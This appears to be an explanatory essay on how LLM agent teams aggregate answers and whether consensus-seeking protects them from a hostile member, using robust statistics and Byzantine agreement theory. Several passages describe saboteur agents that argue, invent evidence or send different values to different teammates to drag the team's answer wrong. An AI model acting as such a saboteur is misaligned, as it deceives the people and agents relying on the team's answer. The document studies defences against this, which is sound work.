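# Does seeking consensus protect LLM teams from hostile members, and what does it cost in expertise? Lessons from robust statistics and Byzantine agreement

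## The claim about LLM teams and the classical trade-off it seems to reverse

An LLM team is a group of software agents that exchange messages about one task and produce one answer. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Like a committee, a team may catch errors that one member would miss and draw on knowledge that one member lacks. But as in a committee, members disagree, some know more than others, and one of them may be working against the rest. Every team therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning the members' answers into one answer. The choice of rule affects how much a good member can help the team and how much a bad one can harm it.

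Statisticians and computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. Robust statistics is the study of how to summarise measurements when some are wrong. Research on Byzantine agreement covers how a network of computers can settle on one value when some malfunction or send false information. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion about LLM teams that seems to contradict a lesson from robust statistics about averaging.

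Companies now use teams of agents outside the laboratory. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), a survey of 204 leaders at US organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, the share of organisations orchestrating multiple agents across workflows rose from 9% to 18% by spring 2026. That figure covers every way of coordinating agents, including the many cases where agents divide the labour, with one writing code while another tests it. The teams discussed here are those whose members all work on the same question and could each have answered it alone.

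### Voting, debate and free discussion

The simplest aggregation rule for such a team is a vote without discussion. Each agent answers alone, and the most common answer wins. If each agent is even slightly more likely to give the correct answer than any other single answer, and the agents err independently, the vote becomes more reliable as agents join.

Debate adds communication before the vote. Each agent first answers alone, then in each later round sees its peers' previous answers and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the team votes. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) treat the plain vote as a debate with zero rounds, so they can measure the effects of voting and debating separately. They ran five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the plain vote 76.9%, and the best of their debate formats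 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Voting accounted for the gain over a single agent, and adding debate reduced that gain. However, each team consisted of identical models, so no member stood out as an expert the others should follow.

Free discussion has the least structure, since nobody assigns roles and the agents can argue, concede and propose whatever they like. Pappu and colleagues tested it with teams of four. Each agent wrote down its own answer before any contact, then stated it to the group. In each of the four rounds that followed, every agent spoke once, in random order, with the whole conversation so far in view. The procedure still ended in a vote. The agents gave their final answers separately, and the majority answer became the team's, with ties broken at random.

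### Experts, hostile members and consensus-seeking

An expert is a team member whose answer on a given task is more accurate than the others', so the same model can be the expert on one question and the weakest member on the next. In some experiments, Pappu and colleagues created an expert by giving one agent privileged information, such as the reasoning behind NASA's ranking of survival equipment for a crew stranded on the Moon. In others, they mixed different models and counted whichever did best on each problem as the expert.

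A hostile member, or saboteur, tries to make the team's answer worse. A weak member has no such aim, but the two may be hard to tell apart from their answers alone. How close a member's answer is to the others', how good the member is and whether it is honest are separate questions. A member that disagrees with everyone else may be the only one that is right, or it may be mistaken or lying.

"Consensus" has two senses in this literature. In *Voting or Consensus?*, by Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), it is a stopping rule under which the agents keep talking until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them accept one shared solution. In the 2026 claim, consensus-seeking is a tendency to move towards agreement even when no rule requires it. The teams of Pappu and colleagues did not have to agree, since the discussion ran for four rounds regardless and a vote followed, but their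 agents still looked for middle ground. In one transcript, the expert argued against ranking a portable heater higher on the Moon list, and a non-expert suggested eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues call this move integrative compromise, and contrast it with deference, in which the non-expert adopts the expert's view.

The habit has turned up in other settings. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many proposed solutions as they liked, the agents often approved all of them, and 59% of those discussions ended without a decision. Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that training models to be helpful and agreeable produces the habit, but they did not compare trained models with their untrained counterparts.

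### The claim and the lesson it seems to contradict

The 2026 claim is that LLM teams blend the views of experts and non-experts when they ought to follow the expert. As a result, they do worse than the expert would alone, but they also appear to resist a member who tries to sabotage them.

The third sentence has the weakest support. Pappu and colleagues observed that a saboteur did little damage. They conjecture that blending was the reason, but their experiment did not isolate its effect.

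The classical lesson concerns two ways to summarise a list of numbers. The mean is their sum divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle number when they are sorted. Suppose five instruments measure a quantity whose true value is 100 and return 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. The mean and median are both 100. If the last instrument fails and returns 1,000 instead, the mean jumps to 279.6 but the median stays at 100. A larger false reading would raise the mean further, without limit, and leave the median unchanged.

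This protection can make the median less precise than the mean when all the instruments work. The mean uses the exact value of every report, so small errors largely cancel, while the median uses the other reports only to find which one is in the middle. When errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the median in large samples is π/2 times that of the mean, so the median needs about 57% more reports for the same precision. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this comparison by simulation. Statisticians call the mean efficient but fragile, and the median robust but less efficient. However, *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) cautions that the mean's efficiency can be arbitrarily low even for distributions very close to normal. Much of the field has looked for rules in between, starting with Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), which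 derived estimators intermediate between the mean and the median.

If blending views is a kind of averaging, the two accounts collide.

| | All members honest | One member hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Classical account of averaging | Efficient: errors cancel | Fragile: one report can drag the result anywhere |
| 2026 claim about LLM teams that blend | Wasteful: the team does worse than its expert | Robust: the saboteur changes little |

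Both entries are reversed, so the two accounts would lead a designer worried about sabotage in opposite directions. Someone who accepts the 2026 claim might leave the agents' tendency to compromise in place as a ready-made safeguard and tolerate the lost expertise. A statistician would tell the same designer to get rid of averaging.

### Four questions that decide whether the analogy holds

The contradiction is real only if "averaging" means the same thing in both rows and happens under the same conditions. That depends on whether the members are equally skilled, whether the answers are bounded, whether teams really average, and what the hostile member can do.

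The textbook case for the mean assumes reports of equal quality, and much of the left-hand column may depend on that assumption. If four members have independent errors centred on zero, each with a variance of 1, their plain average has an error variance of 0.25, a quarter of any one member's. If one member, the expert, still has an error variance of 1 but the other three have a variance of 9, the average has a variance of (1 + 9 + 9 + 9)/16, or 1.75, and the expert would do better alone. Classical statistics does not recommend equal weights for the second team, so a statistician would expect a loss of expertise there. The shortfall almost vanished when Pappu and colleagues gave all four members the expert's information, which is evidence that unequal knowledge causes it.

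The right-hand column depends on whether reports are bounded. The mean is considered fragile because a report can take any value, as with the instrument that returned 1,000 and might have returned a billion. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the usual measure of fragility needs adapting when the quantity of interest belongs to a bounded set. The survival tasks in the 2026 experiments ask for a ranking of 15 items, so a saboteur can't put an item lower than fifteenth. One member of a team of four can shift an item's average position by at most three and a half places, by moving it from first to last.

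The harm can be even smaller than that suggests. Suppose three honest members all give the perfect ranking, the saboteur gives its exact reverse, and the team orders the items by average position. The item that belongs in place *i* receives an average of (3*i* + 16 − *i*)/4, which equals *i*/2 + 4. This still rises with *i*, so the final ranking is perfect. Real members make mistakes, however, and these can swap neighbouring items more easily because the saboteur has halved the distance between their averages. In a team of two, the same saboteur would bring every item to an average of 8 and wipe out the ranking. Still, plain averaging can withstand a hostile member quite well when answers are bounded, even without any special property of language models.

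The teams may not average their answers at all, although the word "compromise" implies that they do. There is a middle position between sixth place and tenth, but not between options B and D of a multiple-choice question, and several of the benchmarks in the 2026 study have answers that are simply right or wrong. The procedure also ends with a majority vote. If three honest members end the discussion with the same answer, the vote discards the saboteur's answer entirely, however extreme it is, which is much closer to how a median behaves than a mean. The robustness might therefore come from the vote and have little to do with blending.

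Averaging could also happen inside the agents, before they vote. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each peer who gives that answer, so its new belief is a weighted average of its old belief and the share of peers who gave each answer. They prove that debate in this model does not change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. A real team may therefore average when its agents update their beliefs and vote when it chooses an answer, and these two steps can have quite different weaknesses.

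Classical theory assumes that a hostile member can submit whatever report does the most damage. In the experiments of Pappu and colleagues, the hostile member was a single agent that held the worst possible ranking and had instructions to worsen the team's result. This is a much weaker opponent than the theory allows for, so a team that withstands it may not withstand a cleverer agent, or two that cooperate.

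In another respect, an LLM saboteur has more power than a bad measurement, because a faulty instrument cannot change the other instruments' readings. The median is robust only if most reports stay honest and accurate. A saboteur in a discussion can argue, invent evidence and win over members who started out right, so one hostile agent in a team of four can lead to two or three wrong answers by the time the team votes. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out a related difference from computer networks. Distributed computing often assumes fixed message formats and well-defined kinds of failure, whereas LLM agents communicate in ordinary language and their failures can be in meaning, such as a fluent, well-formed message that is false.

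## Efficiency and breakdown: what robust statistics says about means, medians and trimmed means

The classical results concern a simpler situation than a team in discussion. Each of *n* members submits one number without seeing the others', and a fixed rule *T* turns the list into one answer. An honest report equals the true value plus an error, while a bad report may take any value. In the standard model the errors are independent and have mean zero and the same variance σ², so every honest member is equally accurate. Independence and equal variance matter a great deal for LLM teams, which often violate both.

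### Efficiency

The efficiency of a rule is the variance of the best available rule divided by the rule's own variance, when all reports are honest. For normal errors, the best rule is the mean, which has variance σ²/*n*.

The median's variance depends on how tightly the reports cluster around the centre, because the middle report is likely to be close to the truth only if many reports are. In large samples this variance equals 1/(4*nf*²), where *f* is the height of the error distribution's density at its centre. A normal density has height 1/(σ√(2π)) there, so the variance is πσ²/(2*n*), or about 1.57σ²/*n*, which explains the factor of π/2 given earlier. The median's efficiency is therefore 2/π, or 64%.

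In small teams, the median can lose less efficiency than that. With an even number of reports, the median is the average of the two middle ones, so a team of four drops its lowest and highest reports and averages the other two. For normal errors, the median's variance is then 0.298σ², compared with 0.25σ² for the mean, so its efficiency is 84%. With five members, the median is a single report, and its efficiency falls to 70%.

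### Influence and breakdown

Efficiency describes a rule's performance only when every report is honest. To describe how bad reports affect a rule, statisticians use the influence function, which measures the effect of a small amount of contamination, and the breakdown point, which measures how much contamination the rule can take before it fails completely.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let *F* be the distribution of the reports and *T*(*F*) the answer that the rule gives for it. Now replace a tiny share ε of the reports with reports that all equal *x*. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, defines the influence of *x* as

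IF(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) of [*T*((1 − ε)*F* + εδₓ) − *T*(*F*)] / ε

where δₓ is the distribution that puts all its mass on *x*. For the mean, the influence is *x* − μ, with μ the mean of *F*, and it grows without limit as *x* moves away. For the median of normal reports, it is +1.25σ for every *x* above the centre and −1.25σ for every *x* below it, so a wild report has no more influence than one just above the centre.

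The statistician John Tukey proposed a version for an actual list of numbers, called the sensitivity curve. It adds one report *x* to *n* − 1 existing ones and multiplies the change in the answer by *n* (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). Four of the instrument readings from the earlier example, 98, 99, 100 and 101, have a mean and median of 99.5. Adding a fifth reading of 102 raises both to 100, a sensitivity of 2.5. If the fifth reading is 1,000 instead, the mean's sensitivity is 900.5 and the median's is still 2.5.

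Influence also explains the efficiency figures. In large samples, a rule's variance is the average squared influence of an honest report, divided by *n*. For the mean, this is σ²/*n*. For the median, every honest report has an influence of about 1.25σ in one direction or the other, so the variance is about 1.57σ²/*n*. The median limits the influence of distant reports, but it loses precision because it gives reports very near the centre just as much influence, when under the mean they would hardly matter.

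The breakdown point of a finite sample of *n* reports is *k*/*n*, where *k* is the smallest number of reports whose replacement can push the answer arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) credits this definition to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983). For the mean, *k* is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/*n* and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For the median, *k* is (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down, which is two reports out of four or three out of five.

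Half is also about the best any sensible rule can do. Suppose adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the rule's answer, as happens with both the mean and the median. An adversary adds a huge number *c* to half the reports. The resulting list is identical to the one we would get if the true value were *c* higher and an adversary had subtracted *c* from the other half. The rule gives only one answer for this list, so its answer can't be close to both possible true values.

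Bad reports can bias an estimator with a high breakdown point even when their share is below that point. Suppose a tenth of a large sample consists of false reports placed far above all the honest ones. The median then falls at the 55.6th percentile of the honest reports, which for normal errors is 0.14σ too high. If a quarter of the reports are false, it is 0.43σ too high. Recruiting more members in the same proportions doesn't reduce this bias. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a corrupted share η, the median's error is at most of order η + 1/√*n*, and only the second term shrinks as the sample grows.

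They also ask how far the answer moves from where it would have been, as distinct from how far it is from the truth. For normal data, changing one report typically moves the median by an amount of order 1/*n*. They prove that no rule with near-optimal accuracy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The accuracy condition is needed because a rule that always answered 50 would never move, but it would be useless.

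### Trimmed means

The α-trimmed mean sorts the reports, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest, so a 10% trimmed mean discards 20% of the reports. It equals the ordinary mean when α is zero and approaches the median as α approaches one half. If the rule drops *g* reports from each end, it takes *g* + 1 false reports to move the answer arbitrarily far, so in large samples the breakdown point is α. Some protocols for agreement among networked computers trim reports in the same way.

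Trimming loses surprisingly little efficiency. For normal errors, the 10% trimmed mean has a large-sample variance of 1.06σ²/*n*, an efficiency of 94%, and the 25% trimmed mean has a variance of 1.20σ²/*n*, an efficiency of 84%. The influence function shows why both do so much better than the median. An observation's influence rises linearly through the middle of the distribution, as it does for the mean, and levels off only at the trimming points, where it reaches 1.60σ with 10% trimming and 1.35σ with 25%.

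An extreme report still has a limited influence, even though the rule throws it away. Adding a false report at the top shifts the cut-off, so that a high honest report which the rule would otherwise have dropped, at least in part, now counts. Tukey had hoped to get this limited influence from Winsorizing, which replaces each extreme value with the nearest one that remains. Huber recounts that, a few years later, trimming turned out to do what Winsorizing was supposed to do.

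Peter Huber's 1964 compromise between the mean and the median chooses the answer with the smallest total penalty over all reports. *Robust estimators* gives the penalty for a report at distance *d* from the answer as *d*²/2 when *d* is at most some constant *c*, and *cd* − *c*²/2 beyond that. A very large *c* produces the mean, and a very small *c* produces the median.

Small teams have fewer options. Ten per cent of four reports is less than half a report, so unless the rule can drop fractions of a report, a 10% trimmed mean of four reports is just the mean. A 25% trimmed mean drops one report from each end, which makes it identical to the median. Without fractional trimming, a team of four can therefore choose only between the mean and the median. Its median has the same 84% efficiency as the 25% trimmed mean, so choosing the median loses less efficiency than the textbook figure of 64%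 suggests.

How much protection to choose is partly a matter of judgement. Huber reports Tukey's view that, for users of these methods, all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same, so the efficiency lost by using the 10% trimmed mean would hardly matter. Huber also warns that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as uncritically using one below 5%.

### When a few reports are merely worse

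The loss of precision from robust methods described so far applies to perfectly normal data. Tukey showed in 1960 how quickly that loss changes when the data are slightly worse than normal. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) describes a model in which most reports have normal errors with variance σ², and a share ε have normal errors with three times the standard deviation (variance 9σ²). Both groups are centred on the truth, so nobody is lying.

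Let ε be one tenth. A single report then has a variance of 0.9 × σ² + 0.1 × 9σ² = 1.8σ², so the mean has a variance of 1.80σ²/*n*. For a given *n*, the median's variance depends only on the density at the centre. The wide group has a third of the normal height there, so the density is 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933 times its old value. Dividing 1.57 by the square of 0.933 gives the median a variance of about 1.80σ²/*n* too. To three decimals, the figures are 1.800 for the mean and 1.803 for the median, a negligible difference in practice. Hampel calls the mean worse at this point, but it becomes worse only when ε is slightly more than a tenth.

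| Rule | Breakdown point | Variance, all errors normal | Efficiency, all errors normal | Variance, a tenth with triple spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.80 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 1.06 | 94% | 1.30 |
| 25% trimmed mean | 25% | 1.20 | 84% | 1.39 |
| Median | 50% | 1.57 | 64% | 1.80 |

(Large-sample values; variances are multiples of σ²/*n*.)

The median is now no worse than the mean, although both are well behind the trimmed means. Contamination of this kind is common, and it is hard to see because many reports from the wide group fall among the good ones. Hampel concluded from the surveys of industrial, medical and scientific data available in 1973 that data sets typically seemed to contain 5% to 10% wrong values.

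Hampel also reanalyzed data on the difference between two sleeping drugs in ten patients, which textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours of extra sleep, and the tenth is 4.6 hours. The mean is 1.58, the 10% trimmed mean 1.40, the 20% trimmed mean 1.33 and the median 1.30. Much of the gap between these estimates comes from the 4.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean and from 0.87 to 1.79 for the 20% trimmed mean, about half the width. Even the median, which people often avoid as inefficient, has a slightly narrower interval than the mean.

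Iverson and colleagues distinguish a stochastic adversary, who replaces randomly chosen reports with draws from a distribution fixed in advance, from an adaptive adversary, who sees all the honest reports before choosing which to replace and with what. Tukey's model is close to a stochastic adversary, and its bad reports are symmetric, so they add noise without pushing the answer in one direction. The breakdown point accounts for an adaptive adversary. A rule that works well with careless members may still work badly against a hostile one.

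### What changes when the scale has ends

Davies and Gather's definition of the breakdown point assumes an unbounded scale, on which two possible answers can lie arbitrarily far apart. If every report must lie on a scale of length *M*, no rule whose answers stay on that scale can break down in this sense, so the breakdown point can't be used to tell good rules from bad ones.

Replacing one report changes the sum by at most *M*, the width of the scale, so *f* hostile members among *n* can move the mean by at most *fM*/*n*. One saboteur in a team of four can shift it by up to a quarter of the scale, or the three and a half places found earlier for a ranking of 15 items. In a team of 100, one saboteur can shift it by at most a hundredth of the scale.

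In the worst case, one changed response can move the median further than the mean. Data privacy researchers study this because they need to know how much one person's record can alter a published figure. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) gives the maximum change as *M*/*n* for the mean and on the order of the whole scale for the median. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith show how the median can move that far in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*. Suppose five members report 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. If one of the zeros becomes 100, the median rises from 0 to 100, while the mean rises from 40 to 60.

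That requires a team split between the two ends of the scale, where the changed report determines which end has the majority. As Nissim and colleagues point out, the median usually moves little, because changing one report can move it only to the next report on either side. If the five reports are 58, 60, 61, 62 and 65, changing one moves the median by at most 1, but changing the 65 to 0 moves the mean by 13. So the median is safer than the mean when the honest members roughly agree, but more dangerous when they are evenly divided.

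The median's typical advantage over the mean depends on how wide the scale is relative to the spread of honest answers. Suppose three honest members and one saboteur answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The true answer is 5, honest errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the saboteur reports 10. (The calculation ignores the fact that a few honest reports would fall outside the scale.) The saboteur raises the mean by 1.25 on average and the median by 0.85, but the median is noisier, so the root mean squared error is nearly the same, at 1.52 for the mean and 1.51 for the median.

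If the scale instead runs from 0 to 100, with the truth at 50, the same honest spread and the saboteur at 100, the mean's typical error rises to 12.5 while the median's stays at 1.51. The classical warning against the mean therefore applies fully on the long scale but hardly at all on the short one. Many outputs one might want from an LLM team, such as a rating out of ten, a probability or a short ranking, are closer to the short scale.

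### What changes when members differ in skill

The assumption of equal skill dates back to Gauss, who, Hampel notes, introduced the normal distribution to suit the mean of "equally accurate" observations. When members differ in skill, the best rule gives them different weights.

Suppose member *i* has error variance σᵢ² and the rule gives that member's report a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the variance of the weighted average is the sum of *w*ᵢ²σᵢ². This variance is smallest when the weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ², which is called inverse-variance weighting, and it then equals 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/σᵢ².

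The earlier team had one expert with a variance of 1 and three members with a variance of 9 each. The inverse variances are 1, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which add up to 4/3. The expert's best weight is therefore 0.75, each of the others gets 1/12, and the combined variance is 0.75.

| How the team combines its reports | Weight on the expert | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.25 | 1.75 |
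| Expert alone | 1 | 1.00 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The equal average is much worse than the expert alone, but following the expert completely isn't the best policy either, because the three weaker members still know something. If the expert has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, the variance is *w*² + 3(1 − *w*)². This is below the expert's own variance of 1 for every *w* between 0.5 and 1, so a team can blend views and still beat its expert if the expert keeps more than half the weight. The best split gives the weaker members a quarter of the total weight. The gain shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 among their errors, the best weight on the expert and the resulting variance both rise from 0.75 to 0.86.

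The weights needn't be exact. Kafadar recounts a bound that Tukey derived in 1948, which uses the ratio of each weight to its optimal value. If *R* is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, the variance is at most 1 + (*R* − 1)²/(4*R*) times the optimum. For *R* = 2 the excess is at most 12.5%, and Tukey told students not to worry about it. If a designer believed that the three weaker members had a variance of 4.5 when it was really 9, the expert would get a weight of 0.6 and the team's variance would be 0.84, still better than the expert alone. Equal weights in this team give *R* = 9 and raise the variance to 2.33 times the optimum. Someone must still know roughly who the expert is. If the team trusts the wrong member, a weight of 0.75 lets that member do three times as much damage as a weight of 0.25 would.

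Tukey's contaminated sample can be seen as a case of the same problem. Nine tenths of the group's members are good, one tenth are worse, and nobody knows which are which. If that were known, inverse-variance weights would reduce the variance to 1.10σ²/*n*, compared with 1.80σ²/*n* for the mean and 1.30σ²/*n* for the 10% trimmed mean. A large group with the expert team's proportions, one good member for every three weak ones, would have a variance of 7.0/*n* under the mean, 6.3/*n* under the median and 3.0/*n* under the best weights. The median beats the mean here even without a hostile member, because the good members' reports cluster near the centre.

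"Efficiency" in statistics and "use of expertise" in a team are therefore different quantities. Efficiency compares a rule with the best rule for a given set of honest reports, and the usual figure of 100% for the mean assumes that those reports are equally accurate. Use of expertise compares the team's result with what it could have achieved by giving the better member more weight, or by following that member outright. The two comparisons agree when all members are equally skilled, because equal weights are then best. They differ in the expert team, where the mean has more than twice the lowest attainable variance.

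The comparison also depends on how one picks the expert. A member who is better on average is a fair benchmark, because a team could in principle learn who that is. Pappu and colleagues instead chose whoever was closest on each problem for their mixed teams, which is a harder benchmark to match. Among four equally skilled members with normal errors, the closest one has a mean squared error of about 0.12σ², half that of the average of all four. A team could therefore fall short of its "expert" on most problems even if it combined its members' reports optimally.

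If a fixed expert's variance is 1 and each of the other *n* − 1 members has variance *v*, the equal-weight average has variance (1 + (*n* − 1)*v*)/*n*². This exceeds 1 exactly when *v* is greater than *n* + 1, and equal averaging then wastes expertise. In a team of four, the others' variance must be more than five times the expert's, which means their typical error must be more than about 2.2 times as large. The average beats the expert below that threshold, while above it classical statistics predicts the shortfall described in the 2026 claim.

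## Byzantine agreement: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

A statistician who applies one of the rules discussed so far, such as the median, has the full list of reports, and everyone else accepts the result. A network of computers may have nobody in that role. Each machine receives messages from the others and computes the answer itself, so a hostile machine can send different values to different machines. Two honest machines may then take the median of different lists and get different answers.

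Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described this difficulty through a story. Several generals surround an enemy city and must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors who may do anything. All the loyal generals should adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues left "bad" undefined and proposed that all loyal generals first obtain the same list of opinions, then apply the same robust rule to it, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split between attack and retreat, and Lamport and colleagues argued that neither decision could be called bad in that case.

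That argument suits a choice between two reasonable plans, but it is less reassuring when the question has a right answer, because a single saboteur can tip an evenly split team towards the wrong one.

### Three generals and one traitor

The generals can build a common list only if each can reliably send one value to all the others. Lamport and colleagues therefore studied a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order the commander sent.

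With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes Byzantine agreement impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so Lieutenant 1 must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

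The result extends to larger groups. A group of *n* generals can withstand *f* traitors only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. If some method worked for 3*f* generals, three generals could use it by each acting out the parts of *f* of them. One traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, so the method would still work, which the three-general result rules out. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound holds for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

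Four generals can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays it to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values received. If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant receives the true order at least twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result.

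The bound depends on the traitor's ability to misreport what others said. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order to retreat, and the loyal lieutenants can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are.

A shared conversation also prevents a saboteur from telling two agents different things. In the teams of Pappu and colleagues, every agent saw the same transcript, so the team already had a common list and the 3*f* + 1 bound does not apply. If all members take the median of that list, the result stays within the honest members' range as long as they outnumber the hostile ones. The stricter bound matters for teams whose agents exchange private messages.

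### Agreement, validity and liveness

Computer scientists usually require three properties of a consensus protocol. Agreement means that no two honest members decide on different values. Liveness, often called termination, means that every honest member eventually decides. Validity limits which values they can decide on, given what the honest members proposed. *On the Validity of Consensus (Extended Version)* (2023) explains that without a validity condition, a protocol could have everyone decide on the same predetermined value. That protocol would satisfy agreement and liveness but would be useless, like the estimator that always answers 50.

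A weak validity condition applies only when all honest members start with the same value, which they must then keep. A much stricter one requires the decision to be some honest member's initial value. Suppose four members, one of them hostile, each choose a different option in a four-option multiple-choice question. Their answers don't show which member is hostile, so no rule can guarantee that the hostile member's option is avoided. With a fifth member, and still only one hostile, at least two members must choose the same option, so at least one honest member chose it. The more options a question has, the larger the team must be for this guarantee.

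When the answers are numbers, the usual condition is that the decision lies between the lowest and highest honest values. Stolz and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity*, proposed the tighter condition that the decision be close to the median of the honest values. *SENATE* (2018) defines "close" as within *f* places of that median when the honest values are sorted, where *f* is the number of hostile members the team must withstand. In a team of ten with nine honest members and *f* = 1, the decision must lie between the fourth and sixth honest values. In a team of four with one hostile member, one place either side of the median covers all three honest values, so median validity adds nothing to the usual condition.

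### Approximate agreement, round by round

In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues gave a simple method for numerical answers. The honest members must finish within a chosen distance ε of one another, and their final values must lie within the range of their initial ones. In each round, every member does the following:

1. It sends its current value to all members, itself included.
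2. It collects *n* values, filling in a default for any member that sent nothing usable.
3. It drops the *f* lowest and the *f* highest.
4. It averages what is left and takes the result as its new value. When *f* is 2 or more, it averages only every *f*-th remaining value, starting from the lowest, because this guarantees faster convergence.

Suppose three honest members hold 10, 11 and 12, and a hostile one sends 50. Each honest member drops the 10 and the 50 and averages 11 and 12 to get 11.5. A plain average would have been 20.75.

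If the hostile member sends 50 to everyone, the honest members all move to 11.5 and agree at once. It can do more damage by privately sending each member a different value, such as 50 to one, 0 to another and 11 to the third. The member that receives 50 still moves to 11.5. The member that receives 0 has the list 0, 10, 11, 12 and moves to 10.5, and the member that receives 11 moves to 11. The spread of the honest values therefore falls from 2 to 1. Dolev and colleagues prove that the spread at least halves in every round, whatever the hostile members send, provided that *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

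The trimming is the same operation as in a trimmed mean, but its purpose here is to keep every remaining value within the range of the honest values. If a hostile value remains, the member has dropped *f* values at least as high. At most *f* − 1 of those can come from other hostile members, so at least one is honest. The same holds at the lower end, so each remaining value lies between two honest ones.

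A hostile member can still delay the result by reporting a false value, because each member calculates how many rounds it needs from the range of values it receives in the first round. With ε set at 0.01, the honest values 10, 11 and 12 would require eight rounds. Adding a false 50 raises this to twelve, and a false report of a million would raise it to 27. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the exaggeration, so the protocol always finishes. This assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If they can take arbitrarily long, the others cannot tell whether a silent member is hostile or slow, and the method of Dolev and colleagues then needs *n* ≥ 5*f* + 1.

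### Validity and truth

Suppose the true value of the quantity the three honest members estimated is 20. The result of 11.5 is far too low, but the protocol has met its guarantees. The honest members agree, their answer lies within the range of their initial values, and the hostile member's value of 50 had almost no effect. Median validity would also accept 11.5. All these conditions compare the decision with what honest members proposed, so a wrong answer can meet the conditions if the honest majority is wrong.

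A team can validly agree on a wrong answer even without a hostile member. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give an example in which three agents work on a sequence of primes. Two answer 17 because of faulty arithmetic, and the third correctly answers 13. Choosing 17 would be valid because honest agents proposed it.

*Proximal Byzantine Agreement* (Shadmon and Arden, 2025) distinguishes validity from accuracy, which measures how far the result is from the true value, and notes that much of the work on approximate agreement does not explicitly consider accuracy. This matters little if honest reports scatter around the truth, as readings from well-calibrated sensors do, because a result near those reports is then likely to be near the truth. It matters a great deal if the honest members share a mistake, as several copies of one language model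 may.

Even when errors are random, closer agreement does not necessarily mean a more accurate answer. The protocol that Shadmon and Arden propose for noisy measurements stops after a single exchange because further rounds would bring the members closer together but obscure the original measurements and reduce accuracy.

Ruan and colleagues consider classical validity too weak for LLM teams because it accepts the weakest agent's answer. They instead require the output to be at least as good as the best answer within some majority of the team. In a team of four, a majority of three might not include the expert, so this condition guarantees only an answer as good as the second-best member's.

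Even that guarantee needs strong assumptions. Ruan and colleagues assume that a failed agent stops responding but never lies, which excludes saboteurs. They also assume that an agent that sees several answers with their reasoning can match the best of them. In experiments by Pappu and colleagues, non-experts often proposed compromises instead.

### What protection costs

The classical protocols need extra machines, messages and time to provide protection. *Consensus*, a textbook chapter from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives a minimum of *f* + 1 rounds for exact agreement. In the 1982 algorithm for unsigned messages, the number of messages grows much faster than the number of rounds, because the lieutenants must relay what others relayed to them.

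| Traitors to withstand | Generals needed | Rounds | Messages to pass on one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

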